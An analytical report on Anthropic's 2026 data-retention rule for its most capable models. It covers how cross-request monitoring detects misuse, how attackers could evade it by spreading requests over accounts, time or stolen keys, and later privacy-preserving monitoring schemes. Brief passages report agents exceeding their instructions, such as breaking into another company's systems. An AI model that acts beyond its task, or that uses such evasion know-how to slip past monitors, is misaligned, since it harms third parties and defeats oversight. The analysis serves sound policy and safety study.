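On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and made 30-day storage of prompts and answers a condition of using either. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 is available only to approved partners, while anyone can buy Fable 5. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. When they block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. More than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, but TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic wanted the stored data in case new exploits appeared.

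The rule applies to Covered Models, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as models whose capabilities are "a substantial step up from prior generations" and create elevated risk if misused. It gives software engineering, work as an agent, scientific reasoning and cybersecurity as examples. The definition mentions capability thresholds but gives no test or score, so customers cannot work out in advance whether the next model will be covered. They have to check Anthropic's list, which began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

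### What Anthropic stores and who may read it

The rule affected customers with ZDR, and Forrester notes that it overrode their existing agreements. They could keep ZDR for older models. Nothing changed for people on consumer plans or for companies that use the ordinary Claude chat service, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

Anthropic stores prompts and the model's answers, and automated systems search them for signs of harm. Anthropic's help article *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gave the period as 30 days, while the list of Covered Models gives it as "at least 30 days".

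In June, Anthropic wrote that its employees could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Approved reviewers used tools that stopped them from exporting, copying or downloading the text, and Anthropic logged each access. Eligible customers could also add customer-managed keys and receive their own records of access.

By 26 July Anthropic had loosened the wording. Reviewers now needed a "controlled access path", and a flag for potential harm was only an example of a reason to grant access. The harm no longer had to be serious, and Anthropic had removed the sentence about copying and downloading. Anthropic promises customers less under the newer wording, though its practice may not have changed.

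Anthropic also widened the exception to deletion. In June, it would keep data past 30 days only if the data was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. By late July, it could also keep data that its automated systems had flagged. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that Anthropic may keep flagged data for up to two years, the same limit that applies to flagged sessions under ZDR. False alarms therefore affect privacy as well as convenience. If a firm sent a million harmless requests a month and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000, Anthropic could keep about 1,000 of that month's requests for up to two years.

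### How each platform enforces the rule

Anthropic applied the rule everywhere it sold the models, but the setting that a customer has to change differs.

| Where the customer uses Claude | What a ZDR customer must do | Who holds the stored text, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Turn on retention for a workspace | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Turn on retention for a workspace | Anthropic |
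| Amazon Bedrock | Change the retention mode of an account or project | AWS |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Enable retention for the model | Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Create a separate Azure subscription without ZDR | Not stated |

A workspace is part of a customer's account with its own settings. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains how a ZDR customer can allow storage in one workspace while the others keep ZDR. Anthropic does not offer ZDR in any workspace with access to a Covered Model, so requests to older models from that workspace presumably also lose ZDR. A law firm that wanted Fable 5 for its own software might create a new workspace for that software and keep handling client documents in its existing ZDR workspace.

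Customers with ZDR could not use the models unless they took action. JetStream Security, a security vendor, says Fable 5 is hidden or disabled for organisations with ZDR, and that Anthropic's servers refuse any request that gets through. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, follows the retention setting of the workspace or cloud account a developer uses to sign in. Companies with ZDR on Claude Enterprise could change the setting for the whole organisation or ask Anthropic to set up a separate organisation for trials.

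Bedrock has the most detailed controls. Suppose a bank has set its AWS account to `none`, the mode that forbids all storage, and one team wants to try Fable 5. Bedrock uses the setting on the team's project if there is one, then the account's setting, and otherwise the model's default. The project has no setting, so `none` applies. Bedrock then checks whether the model permits that mode. In June, AWS listed only one permitted mode for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, `provider_data_share`, under which AWS could store the bank's text and pass it to Anthropic. Bedrock would therefore show Fable 5 as unavailable and block any request to it.

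The bank could change the mode for that one project without exposing the team's use of other models, because Bedrock applied each model's own terms. Even when Fable 5 declined a request and Opus 4.8 answered it, AWS applied Opus 4.8's terms to the answer and did not share it with Anthropic. The bank could also set a company-wide policy to stop employees from choosing any mode other than `none`.

From June, AWS also told Bedrock customers who needed ZDR for compliance that they could apply for an exception. AWS and the model's developer would consider each request by account and model. AWS later added that Anthropic decides who is eligible for ZDR on Claude models. It is unclear whether anyone obtained an exception that summer.

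### Bedrock's change from sharing data to reviewing it

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers' text had stayed inside AWS when they used earlier Claude models on Bedrock. On the day Fable 5 came out, AWS warned customers that once they opted in, their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Anthropic told the same customers in a help article that their data "stays in your AWS environment". The two statements could not both be true of the same arrangement. Perhaps Anthropic was describing what the two companies intended to build, but a customer who read only its article would have been misled about where the text could go.

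CX Today reports that Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June, soon after the arrangement began. Fable 5 had returned by 5 July, when a test in Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* still used `provider_data_share`. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* reports that by 2 September, Fable 5.1 required a different mode, `aws_review`. AWS's guide still described sharing on 16 June, so AWS made the change between then and 2 September. The July test suggests that the change came after 5 July but does not prove it, because Bedrock still accepts the old setting.

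Under `aws_review`, AWS keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, searches it automatically and does not share it with Anthropic. AWS wrote in its retention guide that its staff may review any Fable request, but its abuse detection guide limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. If a customer lets Bedrock route requests between regions, AWS stores the text in the region that handled the request, which could be a problem for a firm that must keep data in one country.

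For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, by contrast, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags. It can re-examine a suspicious request, but it has no record of the harmless-looking ones around it. If an attacker splits a campaign into requests that each look harmless, AWS has a much better chance of finding it in the Fable records.

Anthropic accepted this arrangement even though an attacker could plan an intrusion through Anthropic's API and carry it out through Bedrock, leaving neither company with the whole record. But customers gained a good deal, since no additional company would hold their text. The decision suggests that Anthropic cared more about having someone monitor the traffic than about doing so itself, an idea it later took further with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

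### The attacks behind the rule

Anthropic's main argument for the rule is that classifiers that judge one request at a time miss some kinds of misuse. Companies with ZDR contracts can be a source of misuse if their credentials are stolen, even though they are known businesses and unlikely to be running espionage campaigns themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some of the misuse it had seen in the preceding months came from people who had taken over an enterprise customer's access, and that this was hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

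Anthropic's retention policy also cites the state-sponsored espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. The policy does not explain what first alerted Anthropic to the campaign or whether anyone had to reread stored prompts to recognise it.

A second case comes from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Such an operation could defeat a classifier that examines each session alone, because an agent that logs in to a server with a valid password looks like an administrator, and the theft of the password may appear only in an earlier session. Pogorelec does not report how Anthropic found the operation.

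These cases are good evidence that attackers spread their work over many requests, but weaker evidence that stored text was decisive. Anthropic could have learned of either operation from a single flagged request, a sudden jump in an account's activity or a call from a victim. Stored text would still have helped it work out afterwards which organisations the attackers had reached and warn them. The cases also don't show that the attackers had ZDR. If they used ordinary accounts, Anthropic already kept their text for 30 days under its old rules, and the new rule would have made no difference.

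### How much linking requests can help

The general argument does not depend on those two cases, and a hypothetical example shows how strong it can be. Suppose a classifier scores every request by how suspicious it looks. The scores of innocent requests follow a bell curve, and the provider sets the alarm threshold about 3.09 standard deviations above their average, so that one innocent request in 1,000 triggers it. A careful attacker writes requests that score, on average, only half a standard deviation higher than innocent ones.

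The classifier catches 0.5% of the attacker's requests, since 1 − Φ(3.09 − 0.5) ≈ 0.005, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the attacker sends 100 requests, the chance of at least one alarm is about 38%. But an innocent user who sends 100 requests has a 9.5% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), so a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack.

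Now suppose the provider adds up each user's 100 scores. The gap between the attacker and an innocent user grows by a factor of 100, while random variation grows only by a factor of 10 (the square root of 100), so the gap goes from half a standard deviation to five. If the provider sets an alarm on the total to go off for one innocent user in 1,000, it catches 97% of attackers (1 − Φ(3.09 − 5) ≈ 0.97).

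| Method | Attackers caught | Innocent users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 requests, with an alarm if any one is flagged | 38% | 9.5% |
| 100 scores added together | 97% | 0.1% |

If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, adding up the scores gives a reviewer about 10 false alarms and almost certainly flags the attacker. Judging requests separately gives the reviewer about 950 false alarms and probably misses the attacker.

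The most important assumption is that the provider can tell which requests belong together. An attacker who spread 100 requests evenly over 10 accounts would have about a 7% chance of being caught on any one account and a 49% chance of being caught on at least one. Detection would be even less likely if the attacker used a stolen key and the 100 requests were mixed with 9,900 innocent ones from the same company. Adding up the whole company's scores would then catch the attack only 0.5% of the time, no better than looking at a single request. The provider would need to separate the company's users, for instance with safety identifiers, or notice that the traffic had changed from the week before.

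The example also assumes that the scores are independent, but real scores are not. A penetration tester's requests may all score high for the same innocent reason. If the scores of any two requests from the same user had a correlation of just 0.05, the gap of five standard deviations would shrink to about two (0.5 / √((1 + 99 × 0.05)/100) ≈ 2.05). The provider would then catch about 15% of attackers at the same false-alarm rate, so 97% is closer to a best case for this method than to a prediction.

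The provider can do this arithmetic with only the scores and a way to link them, without keeping any text. Anthropic already keeps its classifier's results for ZDR customers. The example therefore supports linking requests more strongly than storing them.

Stored text can reveal misuse that scores alone would miss. One request might be for a map of a network, another for help reading a password file, and a third for a fast way to copy a database. Each could get an ordinary score, but a model that read all three together might recognise an attempt to steal data. Text also helps reviewers recognise false alarms. And when Anthropic discovers a new jailbreak, it can search the stored requests for other people who have used it, which it could not do using only scores from a classifier that had missed the jailbreak.

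### Why 30 days

Anthropic does not explain in its help articles why it chose 30 days. The most likely reason is that the period was already in use. API customers without ZDR have 30-day retention, according to Anthropic's instructions for workspaces, and OpenAI and Microsoft have used the same period since 2023. Choosing 30 days let Anthropic treat ZDR customers like its other customers.

Retaining data for 30 days works better against some attacks than others. A best-of-N attack could be over in an afternoon, so a week of storage would be enough. But Anthropic's analysis for ASL-3 assumed that an amateur trying to make a biological weapon would need help over weeks or months. In the invented example, an attacker who spread the 100 requests evenly over 300 days would leave only 10 in each 30-day period. If the scores were deleted with the text, the chance of detection would be 49%, the same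 as for 10 separate accounts.

Longer storage would help against patient attackers, but it would also expose more text to thieves and courts, because a provider that keeps traffic for 90 days holds three times as much as one that keeps it for 30. Keeping scores or short summaries after deleting the text might be a better compromise. It would preserve much of the evidence of a slow campaign, although summaries can contain confidential information too.

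### Why Opus models are exempt

Six weeks after announcing the rule, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which did not require 30-day retention. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) described the model as approaching Fable 5's intelligence at half the price. Its score on one programming test was within 0.5% of Fable 5's best. AWS (2026) advertised it as compatible with ZDR. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5 sharpens coding and cybersecurity work on AWS* (2026) reported that it had ZDR by default on Bedrock, where anyone with an AWS account in a supported region could use it. Customers using Claude Platform on AWS had to request ZDR.

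General ability evidently did not determine which models were on the list. Mediafax's *Anthropic lansează un nou model de IA, conceput să fie mai sigur* reports that Anthropic said it had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but well behind at exploiting them, a skill that matters for serious misuse. It scored zero on Anthropic's internal test of exploitation, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Anthropic expected its safeguards to step in 85% less often than Fable 5's.

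This threshold is sensible if the main worry is that a model will carry out attacks. It leaves some risk, since an attacker could use Opus 5 to find a flaw and then write the exploit with other help. But defenders also need to find flaws to fix them, and a rule that covered every model able to find flaws would burden many ordinary programmers.

Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, is much harder to reconcile with the rule. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that it performs at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work". That alone would not matter, given the precedent of Opus 5. But Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that Anthropic judged the model's biology and cybersecurity capabilities comparable to those of Mythos 5.1 and gave it the same protective measures as Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 therefore lacks the gap in dangerous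 capabilities that had justified exempting Opus 5.

On 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Mythos and Fable, but still no Opus model. Anthropic had added the two 5.2 models on 9 November, seven weeks after releasing Opus 5.5, so it probably did not leave Opus out by mistake. For models not on the list, customers keep their existing retention settings, including ZDR.

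Anthropic does not explain why Opus 5.5 is missing from the list, and the omission seems inconsistent with its promise in June to extend the rule to future models with similar capabilities. One possible explanation, based on Anthropic's definition, is that a model that only equals Fable 5.1 is not a substantial step up from it. But Anthropic would then have had to explain why it covered Fable 5.1, which came less than three months after Fable 5. Better safeguards do not explain the difference either, because Fable 5.1 has the same safeguards as Opus 5.5.

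Anthropic could argue that Opus 5.5 is less likely to misbehave on its own. It reports that the model had the best results so far on its automated tests of behaviour and was much less likely than other recent models to act outside the limits it was given. This would reduce the risk of an agent exceeding its instructions, but it would do much less to stop a spy who uses a stolen password to give the model instructions that look legitimate.

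A commercial explanation seems at least as plausible. Anthropic may have wanted to offer its ZDR customers a strong model while it worked on EFS. It has let eligible customers use Fable under ZDR in the meantime, but it chooses those customers and can withdraw the arrangement. Any customer that already has ZDR can keep it with Opus 5.5.

Exempting Opus 5.5 makes the rule less useful. An attacker who knows that Anthropic or AWS stores Fable's traffic can use Opus 5.5 instead, which is nearly as capable, and leave no stored text. Opus 5.5 has the same request-level safeguards as Fable 5.1, but Anthropic introduced the rule because it thought those safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

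## June to August 2026: enterprise and privacy objections to mandatory retention

Microsoft, which sells Claude through its own cloud, reacted to the rule within a day. On 10 June 2026 The Verge reported that the company had limited its employees' use of Fable 5. Juby Babu of Reuters, relaying the report, wrote that Microsoft's lawyers were studying what 30-day storage meant for customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* adds that if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation, its investigators might read it, which would put Microsoft's information in the hands of a rival. The most serious objection was that some companies could not legally accept the rule.

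### What the law requires

Willing (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy rules, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. This is wrong as a general claim, because GDPR protects personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, and doesn't cover proprietary data such as a secret formula. GDPR also lets organisations store personal data if they have a lawful reason, for as long as the purpose requires, and sets no fixed number of days.

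A European firm with ZDR has also done much of the legal work that retention requires. GDPR applies whenever Anthropic's computers handle a customer's name, even briefly, so the firm already needs a lawful reason, a data-processing contract and a legal basis for any transfer outside the EU. If Anthropic keeps the text for 30 days, the firm also has to justify the storage, tell people about it, assess its security and handle deletion requests. GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to answer such a request, and by then Anthropic would have deleted most of the text. Flagged text is harder to deal with because Anthropic may keep it for up to two years.

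A harder question is whose purpose the storage serves. Under GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor follows the controller's instructions. When a bank asks Claude to summarise a complaint, the bank is normally the controller and Anthropic the processor. But the bank didn't ask Anthropic to search the complaint for signs of espionage, so a regulator might decide that Anthropic is a controller for that search. Each company would then need its own lawful reason for its part. They could probably find one, since GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, but the permitted reasons are narrower for health records and other sensitive data. A bank's lawyers could reasonably take weeks to review this, even if they didn't conclude that the storage was illegal.

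The US rules for hospitals, law firms and banks also mostly set conditions on storage and do not forbid it.

| US rules | Is 30-day storage by a provider forbidden? | What the customer must arrange | What could be forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health privacy (HIPAA) | No | A contract that binds the provider to the privacy rules and requires it to report breaches | Sending patient records to a provider that will not sign |
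| Lawyers' duty of confidentiality | Generally no | Reasonable checks on who can read the text, and sometimes the client's consent | Uses that a client or a court has ruled out |
| Bank supervision | No | Checks on the provider before and during the contract, and a plan for leaving it | Sharing a supervisor's confidential findings outside the supervisor's terms |

A hospital needs a HIPAA contract with the provider even under zero data retention, because the provider still processes patient records. Customer-managed encryption keys also don't remove this requirement. The US Department of Health and Human Services applies HIPAA to a cloud company that stores encrypted patient records, even if the company has no key.

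Lawyers worry about privilege, which keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client out of court. A client can lose privilege by sharing those communications with outsiders. But law firms already store email and documents with technology companies, and US courts have generally not treated that as giving up privilege. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, lawyers should get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what its users type. Anthropic largely avoids that problem because it doesn't train on the retained text. Human review is more of a problem, because a lawyer defending an accused hacker will naturally ask Claude about malware, and a classifier is likely to flag that kind of request for someone at Anthropic to read.

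For banks, the closest thing to a prohibition is the rule on reports that supervisors write about them. The Federal Reserve lets a bank share these reports with a technology provider that needs them for its work, if the provider agrees in writing to use them only for the contracted service. It is debatable whether a search for misuse is part of that service.

Financial regulators also often require firms to keep records. US securities brokers, for example, must keep their business communications for at least three years. The difficulty is more about who holds the records than whether they are kept. Anthropic reported that many customers had to notify all of their own customers and update contracts when a new company held their data. Some also had rules about who could see legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and wanted their own trained staff to review any flags.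 In a statement that Anthropic published, Wells Fargo welcomed a system in which "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys".

This extra work can still take a lot of time. A software company with 2,000 client contracts that spent half an hour on each would need 1,000 hours, more than half a year of one person's time. The company may also have promised its clients that no outside company would store their data. Turning on retention for that data would then break a contract even if no privacy law forbade it, so the company could truthfully say that it was not allowed to use Fable 5. However, it could ask its clients to change the terms, which it could not do with a legal ban.

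A company that refused Fable 5 could still have its data retained, because its suppliers could use the model. Forrester warned that any software vendor could enable such a model overnight. It advised companies to make vendors disclose which models they used and where the data went, and to tighten contract terms on storage.

### Copies that thieves and courts can reach

Even lawful storage creates a copy that someone can steal. A thief who broke in once would get about 30 days of a customer's text, along with anything Anthropic had kept for longer. An intruder who stayed for six months could read everything that arrived in that time. ZDR would leave little old text to steal, although someone inside the live system might still read requests as they passed through.

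The text is also becoming more revealing. Willing notes that Fable 5.1 can work for days across several applications, answer Slack requests and operate a web browser. The record of such a job could reveal far more about a company's business than a few questions typed into a chatbot.

Anthropic keeps its copy of the text in addition to the customer's own logs, so the customer's total risk rises. This is true even though Anthropic sensibly limits who can read its copy and many customers probably guard their own logs less carefully.

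Court orders are a separate problem, because a judge can make a provider keep text it has promised to delete. This happened to OpenAI in 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says the court made OpenAI preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, even ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never held their data.

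The order did cover business customers with ordinary 30-day storage on the API. If one of them sent a prompt in late April 2025, OpenAI would normally have deleted it by late May, but still had it in September. The court ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI went back to deleting new logs on schedule, but had to keep those it had already saved. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The sample did not include API customers' data.

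Anthropic's rule moved customers from the group the 2025 order exempted to the group it covered. Orders this broad are rare, and someone who wants a particular company's records can usually demand them from the company itself. But customers who chose ZDR to avoid this risk lost that protection, and better security at Anthropic would not restore it.

Forrester also raised the possibility of government access, noting that the 30-day period matched a White House order on AI. The connection seems weak, because the order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models, not customers' prompts, with the government before release, and 30 days was already the usual storage period.

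### Whether a vetted company is a likely attacker

Companies with ZDR could also complain that Anthropic was monitoring the wrong people. A large bank has a legal department, supervisors and a reputation to protect, so it is an unlikely base for a hacking campaign. A criminal would find it easier to open a new account under a false name.

Criminals can also misuse the account of a legitimate customer, such as a bank. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, relays Anthropic's account of attackers who took over a customer's login or API key and used it against that customer's own systems, data, employees or customers. Anthropic said it had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. This is better evidence for cross-request monitoring than the espionage cases, in which it was unclear whether linking requests had been decisive.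 It doesn't show how common such attacks are among ZDR customers, since Anthropic could link requests only where it had retained them.

The bank may be unable to detect this kind of theft from its own logs. Its software records only the requests that pass through it, and a thief with the API key can send requests straight to Anthropic from another computer. The bank might notice a larger bill, but only Anthropic would receive the text of the thief's requests. Accepting requests only from approved internet addresses, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, would stop many such thieves without any data retention.

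A company's good reputation is also weak evidence about its individual employees. If one in 50,000 employees would misuse a powerful model, a bank with 200,000 staff would have about four such people. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview are a real example of the insider problem. The Next Web reports that they used models outside their assigned work. But Anthropic learned about them from a tip, so the case is better evidence of insider risk than of the value of monitoring.

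Agents that exceed their task are another reason not to rely on the customer's reputation. An honest hospital could give an agent a harmless job, and the agent could break into another company's system, much as OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. A stored record would help the hospital and Anthropic work out what happened, and monitoring might stop the agent sooner.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives the critics some support. It describes hacking operations from December 2025 to August 2026, all of which used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Customers therefore had to give up ZDR for models with no known case of this kind, while the models that attackers had used remained available under ZDR.

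Anthropic credits the safeguards on Fable and Mythos for the clean record, and it may be right. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months, and attackers may have stayed with tools they knew. Some may also have avoided Fable because they knew Anthropic was storing its traffic, in which case the retention rule would partly explain the clean record.

On 1 September, Anthropic accepted part of the objection and announced that eligible customers could use Fable under ZDR until its new monitoring system was ready. It evidently thought the risk from those customers was tolerable for a few months.

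### Attackers with other models

An attacker who wants to avoid Anthropic's data retention can use a rival's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If that model is as capable as Fable 5, the rule burdens honest customers and does little to stop determined attackers.

How soon that happens depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months on its index of general capability. According to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other AI companies might have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and might release them without similar safeguards. This prediction includes companies that keep their weights private, so an open-weight equivalent could take longer.

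A post on ai.rud.is gives the opinion, without citing any test, that the wait is already over and that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, is as capable as Mythos 5. Comparing general ability can also be misleading, because an open-weight model could, like Opus 5, come close to Fable at ordinary programming and still be much less useful for an attack.

Even a few months' delay can help, because defenders can use the stronger model to fix flaws before attackers have a similar one. If defenders fixed 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month, they would have fixed 27% after three months and 72% after a year (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27 and 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). This estimate ignores new flaws, and an attacker may need only one remaining flaw. In biology, a short delay probably helps less, because developing and stockpiling a vaccine can take years.

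The retention rule accounts for only part of any delay. Fable's classifiers would still block many attacks without it, and attackers could use OpenAI's ZDR service as soon as OpenAI's models were good enough, or Opus 5.5 from late September.

Displacement is a weaker objection for stolen credentials, because a thief who has broken into a company will often use whichever model the company already pays for. It hardly applies to agents that go beyond their task, since an honest customer has no reason to switch models to escape monitoring. The objection is strongest for skilled attackers who plan ahead, and they were one of Anthropic's main reasons for introducing the rule.

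### The cost of acting alone

In a passage of its August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. The company still called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

On 19 August, five days after Anthropic published the report, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero data retention to approved business customers for its most capable models. It also previewed a system to look for misuse without reading those customers' text. Companies that disliked Anthropic's rule therefore had a large competitor to turn to.

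Losing customers over mandatory retention matters for safety as well as for Anthropic's revenue. If a bank moves from Fable to a rival's ZDR service, Anthropic can no longer monitor any of its requests, and the rival may see less than Anthropic would have with ordinary request-level safeguards and a long-standing relationship. A rule that only one developer adopts can therefore reduce monitored traffic across the industry. The rule would work much better if every leading developer adopted it, though it still wouldn't cover open-weight models.

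The day after OpenAI's announcement, news leaked that Anthropic planned to let businesses store their retained data in their own cloud accounts. CNA's *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy, source says* reports that they would still have to keep the data for 30 days. According to CNA's unnamed source, Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce, so OpenAI's announcement probably did not cause it. The plan also fits Anthropic's risk report, because the company was giving up possession of the data but keeping the 30-day requirement.

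### Evidence of lost customers

Many companies disliked the rule, but it is hard to tell how many refused to use Fable 5 because of it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* claims that "many businesses declined" but gives no number. The named examples are anecdotes:

- Microsoft limited its own employees' use while its lawyers reviewed the terms. This was a delay in internal use by a company that also competes with Anthropic, and The Verge relied on unnamed sources.
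- The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because storage could have exposed its private questions. It is a tester with an unusual need for secrecy, so its refusal says little about ordinary buyers.
- Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document-storage company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change its position because "they'll see it in the revenue". Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes him from a call with investors. He was guessing about Anthropic's sales, not reporting a loss.

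Anthropic said it had discussed the problem with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It reported that these companies generally understood the reasons for retention, but many found it difficult to use models that required it. Anthropic was promoting its new system at the time and chose which customers to quote, so it had some reason to emphasise their support, but less reason to exaggerate their difficulties with its own rule.

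*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review by the blogger thezvi of the company's prospectus for investors, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. That growth would be extraordinary for most companies but was slow for Anthropic. The review mentions Fable's retention problems as one possible cause, alongside disappointing Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI and a possible summer lull, so the revenue figures can't show how much retention mattered.

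A government order makes the figures even harder to interpret. In June the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Some companies may have objected to storage, but none could have used Fable 5 in late June anyway. Price was also a complaint, and when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it estimated that typical jobs would cost 25% less. Any later rise in sales could therefore be due to the lower price as much as to the return of ZDR.

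Anthropic could better estimate the retention rule's effect on adoption by comparing how quickly customers with and without ZDR adopted Fable 5 after it returned in the summer. If both groups had adopted earlier models at similar rates, a large gap would suggest that the rule deterred customers. Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

Anthropic's effort to find an alternative suggests that it took the commercial risk seriously. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, as saying that the company spent hundreds of hours working with customers. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to act before many business customers left.

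## August to December 2026: monitoring data that the developer does not hold

Many of the companies that disliked Anthropic's storage rule accepted that someone should look for misuse across many requests. They objected to who would review them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains. Between August and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced systems that search a customer's text automatically, without letting the developer's staff read it. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) can both work on text that the customer stores. OpenAI also began testing Private Inference, which would hide the text from OpenAI even while its model was answering.

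### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, while it was testing the system with a few customers. Suppose one of them is a drug company with ZDR whose chemists use an OpenAI model. Request-level safeguards still check each question. The drug company keeps the prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together.

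If they find a dangerous pattern, the company receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the risk, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff cannot see the text, even after a flag. The company can investigate using its own records, and may choose to send OpenAI some of the text to explain what its chemists were doing or to appeal.

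If OpenAI used 20 categories and four levels of severity, there would be only 80 possible signals, each carrying about 6.3 bits of information (log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3), which is too little to reconstruct a prompt. But OpenAI would still learn that someone at the drug company had apparently asked about, say, biological weapons, which the company might consider confidential.

OpenAI was also developing an option in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls. This might suit a firm that does not want to run its own storage. OpenAI uses the name ZDR only for the version in which the customer stores the text.

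In both versions, the monitoring software has to read unencrypted text at some point. OpenAI promises that its personnel will not see the text, but this does not rule out processing by its systems. Its announcement does not explain where the software runs, how it gets to use the customer's key, or what would stop an employee from changing it to send out more than a category and severity.

OpenAI planned to answer such questions in a technical white paper in September and to begin the rollout that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not yet public, and there is no clear sign that OpenAI has published the paper since. The system was evidently available to some customers by November, because OpenAI made it a condition of using GPT-6 Cyber under ZDR.

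### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. Customers can choose separately whether to store the data themselves, use their own encryption keys, and have only automated systems review their data. Anthropic uses the name EFS ZDR for the version in which it stores nothing, and now calls its older arrangement Legacy ZDR.

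Suppose a bank sets up EFS ZDR to use Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API. The bank creates storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account, sets the access rules and supplies a key. When an employee's program sends a prompt, Anthropic's servers read it, run the usual classifiers and return an answer. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic then transfers the text to the bank's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy.

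The bank now holds an encrypted record, which Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record may contain the model's reasoning as well as the prompt and answer, and the bank's staff cannot read it directly. One likely reason for sealing it is that competitors could use the reasoning to train their own models. Sealing also makes it harder for a dishonest employee to find and edit the record of a particular conversation.

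Automated systems scan a rolling window of the bank's traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by breaking into an internal database. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create an EFS alert record. Anthropic calls this record a "Safety Case", which is confusing because engineers already use that term for a structured argument that a system is safe.

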